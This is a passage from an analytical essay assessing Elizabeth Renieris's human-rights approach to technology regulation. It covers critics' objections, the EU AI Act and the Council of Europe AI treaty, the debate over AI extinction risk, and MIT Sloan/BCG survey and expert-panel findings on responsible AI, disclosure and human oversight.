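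Renieris had largely answered this question in the Singularity interview earlier that year. She wanted courts and regulators to stop treating technology companies as exceptional. An app that provides banking should meet the standards for banks, ordinary liability law should cover a dangerous digital product, and discrimination law should cover a biased hiring tool without a special statute like New York City's. For irreparable harms, she suggested closer scrutiny of mergers, safety standards and even bans on some technologies. This is a usable programme, though most of it is ordinary law with human rights as the justification. The bans are also hard to reconcile with her dislike of laws written for particular technologies.

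LeVasseur had already raised a similar doubt, writing for Internet Safety Labs, which had published Renieris's essay on a building code for software. She agreed that human rights should come first, but thought people could enforce them only through laws, and that someone would have to define and measure software safety. The safety standards Renieris mentioned would do this, but Renieris did not say what they should contain.

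Su also points out that lawyers have always conceived of rights as constraints on the state, whereas most of the companies in Renieris's book are private. The best reply is that human rights law also obliges states to protect people from one another. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated a man's right to private life because its courts had not adequately protected him when his private employer monitored his messages. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) say that companies should respect human rights too, but they are not binding. The objection is therefore partly right, because a shopper whose state has passed no suitable law may have to bring a case against the state to obtain protection from the shop. The São Paulo judge did apply constitutional rights directly to a company, but stressed that ViaQuatro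 was providing a public service.

Su's last objection is harder to answer. She asks who should own and control technology companies, and whether rights centred on individual autonomy can correct inequalities built into the digital economy. She observes that privacy became a "ubiquitous mantra" in the same years that surveillance capitalism grew. Renieris can reply that she wants merger scrutiny and that her book calls for a more collective approach to privacy, since one person's headset also records bystanders. Economic and social rights could also support an argument against excluding poor people from essential services. But a merger can give one company control of a whole market without violating any identifiable person's rights. Human rights might give a reason for concern about that, but regulators would have to use competition law to decide whether to block the deal, and neither body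 of law settles who should own the company.

Dao (2024), in *A Historiography of Amnesia*, attacks the appeal to history that Su admired. He argues that Renieris returns to a "nostalgic fantasy" of human rights as uncontested and above politics, and that her argument obscures a large body of critical scholarship. Human rights law may still be useful against the camera, but Dao's criticism counts against the idea that human rights offer neutral ground, because people would disagree about whether a smile is a thought and how much commercial benefit can justify watching someone smile.

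### Proposals for new rights

Other scholars are more willing than Renieris to add new human rights. The legal scholar Nita Farahany proposes a right to cognitive liberty, or control over one's own brain and mental experience. If its drafters included inferences from faces, this right could settle the question about the smile more clearly than freedom of thought does. Renieris would try freedom of thought first because she fears that overlapping laws weaken one another.

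Wendy Wong, a political scientist, argues for a right to data literacy. In the Next Big Idea Club's *We, the Data*, she shares Renieris's view that the concerns go beyond privacy and free expression, and stresses that data lasts and that others can link it. Literacy might help people challenge a policy on cameras, but it would not help shoppers who do not know that the screen is monitoring them. It also risks putting a burden back on individuals that Renieris wants to lift from them.

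The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Dafna Dror-Shpoliansky disagree with Renieris more directly. According to Su, they call for digital human rights, with new holders of both rights and duties. If the new duty holders included companies, this would deal with the objection that rights bind only states, which Renieris's proposal does not fully do. But states would have to agree on the new duties, and courts would have to decide what counts as digital, a distinction Renieris thinks no longer exists.

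### How far has the law moved?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes some steps toward Renieris's approach. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI, including social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The shop could not use its camera to monitor its staff's moods, but Article 5 does not generally forbid reading customers' emotions. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people exposed to it, so shoppers would mostly get another notice. Pereira and Rodrigues (2025), in *Emotion Recognition Technology and Fundamental Rights*, find that EU laws on such technologies have not always taken entertainment platforms into account.

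Another part of Article 5 is closer to what Renieris wants. It bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether or not anyone processed personal data, so it might catch the invented lender that targeted whole postcodes, although a regulator would have to prove the exploitation, the distortion and the likely harm.

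The ban on reading emotions at work, by contrast, still depends on data. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, which it defines as a type of personal data. The sensor that judges a crowd by its noise would therefore fall outside both this ban and the GDPR.

Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people may suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator of the results. This is close to the analysis of the camera above, except that the article does not require an organisation to abandon a system that does badly in the assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness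 or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary clothes shop is exempt, but a metro operator like ViaQuatro would probably be covered if it were in the EU. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals would delay this part of the Act.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, provide remedies for violations, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. The treaty will come into force once five states have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It creates no new human rights, which fits Renieris's preference for using existing ones, although it still covers only one technology. Each state can choose whether to apply the treaty's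 obligations directly to private companies or take other suitable measures, so the shop's duties would depend on the country it was in.

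## What does Renieris say about regulating AI?

While European lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, public debate turned to whether AI might wipe out humanity. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers behind modern AI.

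In the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, Renieris said she worried more about risks closer to the present. She expected AI to increase misinformation, inequality and the number of automated decisions that are unfair, "inscrutable and incontestable". Someone refused a loan, for example, would be unable to find out why or challenge the refusal. She also said that many AI tools "free ride" on human experience, because companies train them on text, art and music made by people, which the tools can then imitate. In her view, this had moved great wealth and power from the public to a few private companies.

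Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that people should not treat present and future risks as competing concerns, since work on some of today's problems can help with later ones. Renieris told the BBC which risks worried her more, but this doesn't contradict him, because she did not claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other risks. In the BBC's report, that claim came from Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, who based it on how little AI could do at the time. AI has since become far more capable, which weakens Narayanan's argument but not Renieris's, because unfair decisions can spread further as AI improves.

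Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, they ran three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had seen dramatic warnings. In a summary quoted in the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes lists bias, misinformation and job losses as the threats people consistently put first.

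This is good evidence that members of the public can worry about more than one kind of risk, but it isn't evidence about governments, which have limited time to legislate and limited money for regulators. Renieris does claim that governments are being distracted, but she blames calls for a new global regulator rather than warnings of extinction.

### Enforcing existing law first

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI more capable than people. In an interview with *Information Age* that year, Renieris called the wish to start from a clean slate "a way to defer and deflect" from laws that already applied. She suspected that some advocates of a global regulator knew that rivalry between countries made one unlikely, and would be content to operate without one. She compared them to the internet campaigners of the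 1990s who argued that old laws did not belong in cyberspace.

As in the Singularity interview, Renieris wanted regulators to apply ordinary law to technology companies, and she estimated that existing law could cover at least 90% of the uses of AI. She said the regulators lack money and training. A new agency would compete with them for both and have none of their experience in applying old laws to new technology.

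Renieris would start with competition law. She argued that large technology companies let start-ups that get little scrutiny develop a product, then buy the start-up or bring its work in-house and spread the product at a scale nobody can govern. Her example was OpenAI, which she said Microsoft had "absorbed", but Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI without acquiring it. The example therefore fits her proposal less well, because merger law is easier to apply to a purchase than to a partnership.

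The 90% figure is a guess, and it counts uses of AI rather than the harm they might do. In one of the Center for AI Safety's scenarios, someone uses a drug-discovery tool to make chemical weapons. Criminal law can punish that person afterwards, but it does not usually require anyone to test the tool before releasing it. The remaining 10% could therefore include some of the worst cases. Renieris's suspicion about motives doesn't show that a new regulator is unnecessary either, since a company might welcome delay and still be right that the world needs one. She accepted that some global cooperation was necessary, but said governments had already been cooperating for at least a decade, through the OECD and other bodies.

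### What the executive surveys found

The interview gives Renieris's own opinions. Most of her recent writing on AI appears in a series that *MIT Sloan Management Review* has published with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) since 2022. The series combines global surveys of executives with a panel of experts, who say how much they agree with a given statement and explain why.

Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022) reported on the first survey in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*. David Kiron is an editorial director at MIT Sloan Management Review, and Steven Mills is BCG's chief AI ethics officer. The survey covered 1,093 executives at organisations with annual revenues above $100 million, according to BCG's announcement, *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research* (2022). Of these, 84% thought responsible AI should be on top management's agenda,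 but only 25% said their organisation had a comprehensive programme. Other figures in the announcement are hard to reconcile with that 25%. Just over half of respondents had any programme, and 79% of those described its implementation as limited in scale and scope, so only about 11% of the whole sample had a programme they didn't describe as limited.

The next survey came a few months after ChatGPT's release. In *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*, Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2023) warned that companies' growing use of outside AI tools was a particular problem where responsible AI programmes focused on systems built in-house. Some employees were also using such tools without their managers' knowledge. The survey of 1,240 respondents found that tools from outside suppliers accounted for 55% of AI failures, and that a fifth of the organisations using such tools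 did not assess their risks at all (BCG, 2023).

Because 55% of the reported failures came from bought tools, a programme limited to in-house systems would miss more than half of them. This does not show that bought tools are less safe than home-made ones. In the same survey, 53% of organisations used only bought tools and 78% relied on them heavily, so one would expect a large share of failures to come from them anyway.

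One result fits Renieris's case for existing law. About half of the organisations said that rules not written for AI applied to their use of it, and 32% of these reported AI failures, compared with 38% of the rest. But the difference is small, and the regulated group included many banks, insurers and hospitals, which may be more careful for other reasons. Organisations that report fewer failures may also just be detecting fewer of them. In the same results, organisations that used seven methods to check outside tools found lapses more than twice as often as those that used three, and BCG counts this in favour of more checking.

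The share of "Leaders" in responsible AI rose from 16% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, but different people answered each year, so this may not be a real improvement. The label also depends entirely on what executives reported, as nobody inspected their companies' AI. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers used three survey questions about what an organisation counts as part of its responsible AI programme, how fully it has adopted those measures, and what the respondent personally regards as responsible AI. Software then sorted respondents into three groups with similar answers, and the researchers called the most mature group Leaders.

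### How to read the expert panels

The panels' results cannot stand for the views of AI experts in general, because the panels are small and the organisers choose their members, many of whom work for companies that use or sell AI. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* drew on 18 experts in 2023, and a panel in 2025 had 30. In 2024, the percentages on one question fit a panel of 36, so one person changing their answer would have moved the result by almost three percentage points.

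The panelists may also interpret the same statement differently. In 2023 half of them agreed that responsible AI programmes effectively address the risks of outside tools. The organisers had thought the statement was straightforward, but found that some panelists had described what organisations do and others what they ought to do, so the reasons panelists gave are more informative than the percentages.

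The results also don't show what Renieris herself thinks, because the panelists cast the votes and she co-writes the commentary with Kiron and Mills, and more recently with Anne Kleppe as well. The advice in the articles may be sound, but BCG, one of the publishers, has a commercial interest in it. Mills helps BCG's clients set up responsible AI programmes, and the articles regularly include advice to invest in them.

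### Were companies ready for the AI Act?

*Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024, reports the panel's views on whether organisations would be ready for the Act's requirements as they took effect over the next 12 months. About 47% thought they would not, 20% thought they would, and the rest took neither side. Rainer Hoffmann of the German energy company EnBW expected large companies to struggle even to find all the AI they used and work out which systems the Act covered. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute expected organisations to be unsure what the Act demanded and to struggle to put its legal requirements into practice. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation guessed that this would take most of a decade.

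The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, with its parts applying in stages under Article 113. The bans began in February 2025. Duties on makers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, followed in August 2025. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed in its Digital Omnibus to delay these last two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It explained that the technical standards companies needed were late and that some member states had been slow to appoint regulators.

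The Commission's reasons support Laux's diagnosis, since a company can hardly build a system to an unfinished standard. They do not prove the 47% right, because the panel's 12 months ended well before the high-risk rules were due, and the parts of the Act due soonest began on schedule. One panelist, Yan Chow, seems to have misread the timetable. He worried about a six-month deadline for high-risk products, but that deadline applied to banned uses.

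The delay strengthens Renieris's argument for using existing laws. An earlier article in the series, MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management*, made the same point, advising companies not to wait for new regulation because "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". In that article, 62% of the panel doubted that organisations were sufficiently expanding their ability to manage AI risks.

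### Binding rules and independent watchdogs

*How to Hold General-Purpose AI Producers Accountable* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025) contains the series' strongest demands of governments. In it, 73% of the panel agreed that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek "can be held accountable" for how they develop their products. Panelists could agree with this without believing that the companies are held accountable now. Philip Dawson of Armilla AI, for example, agreed but said that the developers of these models "remain largely insulated from liability in practice".

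Dawson explains that most binding rules apply to the company that deploys a model. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model and the chatbot gives false advice about a loan. The fault may lie in the model, in the bank's instructions to it or in how the customer used it, and it is hard to prove which. The customer will probably complain to the bank, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. Amit Shah, the founder of Instalily, compared developers to carmakers, who do not answer for every reckless driver. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank replied that carmakers must still meet safety standards. The panelists' most useful suggestion was to divide responsibility according to control, so that the developer would answer for tasks such as choosing the training data and testing the model.

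The article calls binding rules "necessary but not sufficient". It also recommends independent watchdogs with technical expertise and enough money to enforce regular audits, investigate complaints and require developers to publish information. It recommends that developers accept liability for harm their models cause, and that other businesses take more part in drafting the rules, because they had largely stayed away from key EU working groups and left model developers overrepresented.

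The proposal for watchdogs conflicts with Renieris's fear in 2023 that new agencies would take resources from existing ones. Both positions make sense if a watchdog oversees only the models themselves, which financial or health regulators cannot easily inspect, and leaves those regulators to oversee how the models are used. The article does not make this distinction or specify who would pay. Because she co-wrote the series with others, its recommendation is weak evidence that she changed her mind.

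### Telling customers about AI

Kiron, Renieris and Mills (2024) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* that support was higher still, at 84% of the panel, for making companies tell customers when their products use AI. They advised companies to write disclosures in plain language, put them where customers will see them, and go further than the law requires.

Such disclosure looks much like the notice that Renieris's book says has failed to protect people. Hoffmann himself warned that people would ignore AI disclosures as they ignore privacy statements. The proposal is more defensible when a disclosure gives people a way to act on it. Ben Dias, then at easyJet, said a company should tell customers how to reach a human to challenge the AI's decision. That would answer Renieris's complaint about "incontestable" decisions, provided the human has the power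 to change them.

### Human oversight and work

A human reviewer also needs to know why the AI reached its decision. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025), 77% of the panel rejected the idea that effective human oversight reduces the need for AI systems to explain their decisions. A loan officer who sees only the word "refuse" has little basis for disagreeing and will probably follow the recommendation. But the panelists were divided on whether good explanations are possible. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become too complex, and Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute said strong oversight must sometimes make up for a lack of explainability.

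One proposal is that companies should compare how often staff reject the AI's recommendations in practice with how often testers rejected them. This would help even when nobody can explain the model. If testers rejected one recommendation in ten and loan officers reject one in a thousand, the officers are probably not checking, unless the system or the applicants have changed.

The 2026 articles are about the people who do this checking. In April, nearly 80% of the panel agreed that responsible AI should cover effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact*. People Managing People's *There's a Name for What's Happening to Your Employees' Judgment* credits the resulting article, *Beyond the Model*, to Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe, and lists the five effects it describes: overreliance on AI, loss of skills, disempowerment, more intense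 work and "AI brain fry", or mental exhaustion from working with AI. In the *Information Age* interview three years earlier, Renieris had predicted that AI would transform white-collar jobs more than replace them. The five effects fit that prediction, but they don't show whether jobs disappear.

In May, a second article, Career Ahead's *Beyond Verification*, reported that 84% of the panel thought responsible AI efforts would fail unless organisations developed people with the expertise to verify AI's output. Together the two articles describe a problem for any policy that relies on human oversight, because people who depend on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

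Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil and a regular panelist, wanted more attention paid to power, as well as skills. On delivery and driving platforms, software sets prices, allocates shifts and ranks workers. Bioni proposed that unions negotiate for consultation before a company introduces AI, information about automated decisions, and limits on surveillance. This fits Renieris's wider argument better than most of the series' advice does, because workers would have a say in the rules and could hold the company to the agreement.

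### Does the advice to companies fit the book?

In *Beyond Data*, Renieris objects that companies redefine privacy in ways that leave their power intact. They could do the same with responsible AI. The surveys define it as a framework for making AI serve individuals and society "while still achieving transformative business impact", which leaves open what a company should do when the two conflict. In the announcement of the 2022 results, Renieris encouraged organisations to view responsible AI as an expression of their "deeper corporate culture and values". A human rights lawyer would normally want the standard to come from outside the company, especially if the company's culture is the problem.

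The conflict is clearest in the advice on international rules. In 2024, 72% of the panel disagreed that countries' standards were aligned enough for global companies to implement responsible AI across the organisation. Renieris, Kiron and Mills responded in *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* that companies should comply with the law wherever they operate and choose an internal standard. Where the law is silent or unclear, they should adapt common principles to social, cultural, political and "commercial realities". The book relies on human rights because they are supposed to hold whatever a company's commercial position.

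The series can reasonably be defended because its readers are managers, who cannot pass laws but can decide now whether to test a hiring tool, and better practice protects some people while legislators debate. The articles also treat compliance as a minimum, and the one on GPAI calls for binding rules and outside investigators. To match the book, the advice would need a few additions, such as publishing audit results, giving affected people a way to challenge the company, and naming the uses of AI it should refuse even when they are profitable. The articles come close to the first two but say much less about refusal, which matters most when a system works as intended and its intended use harms people.
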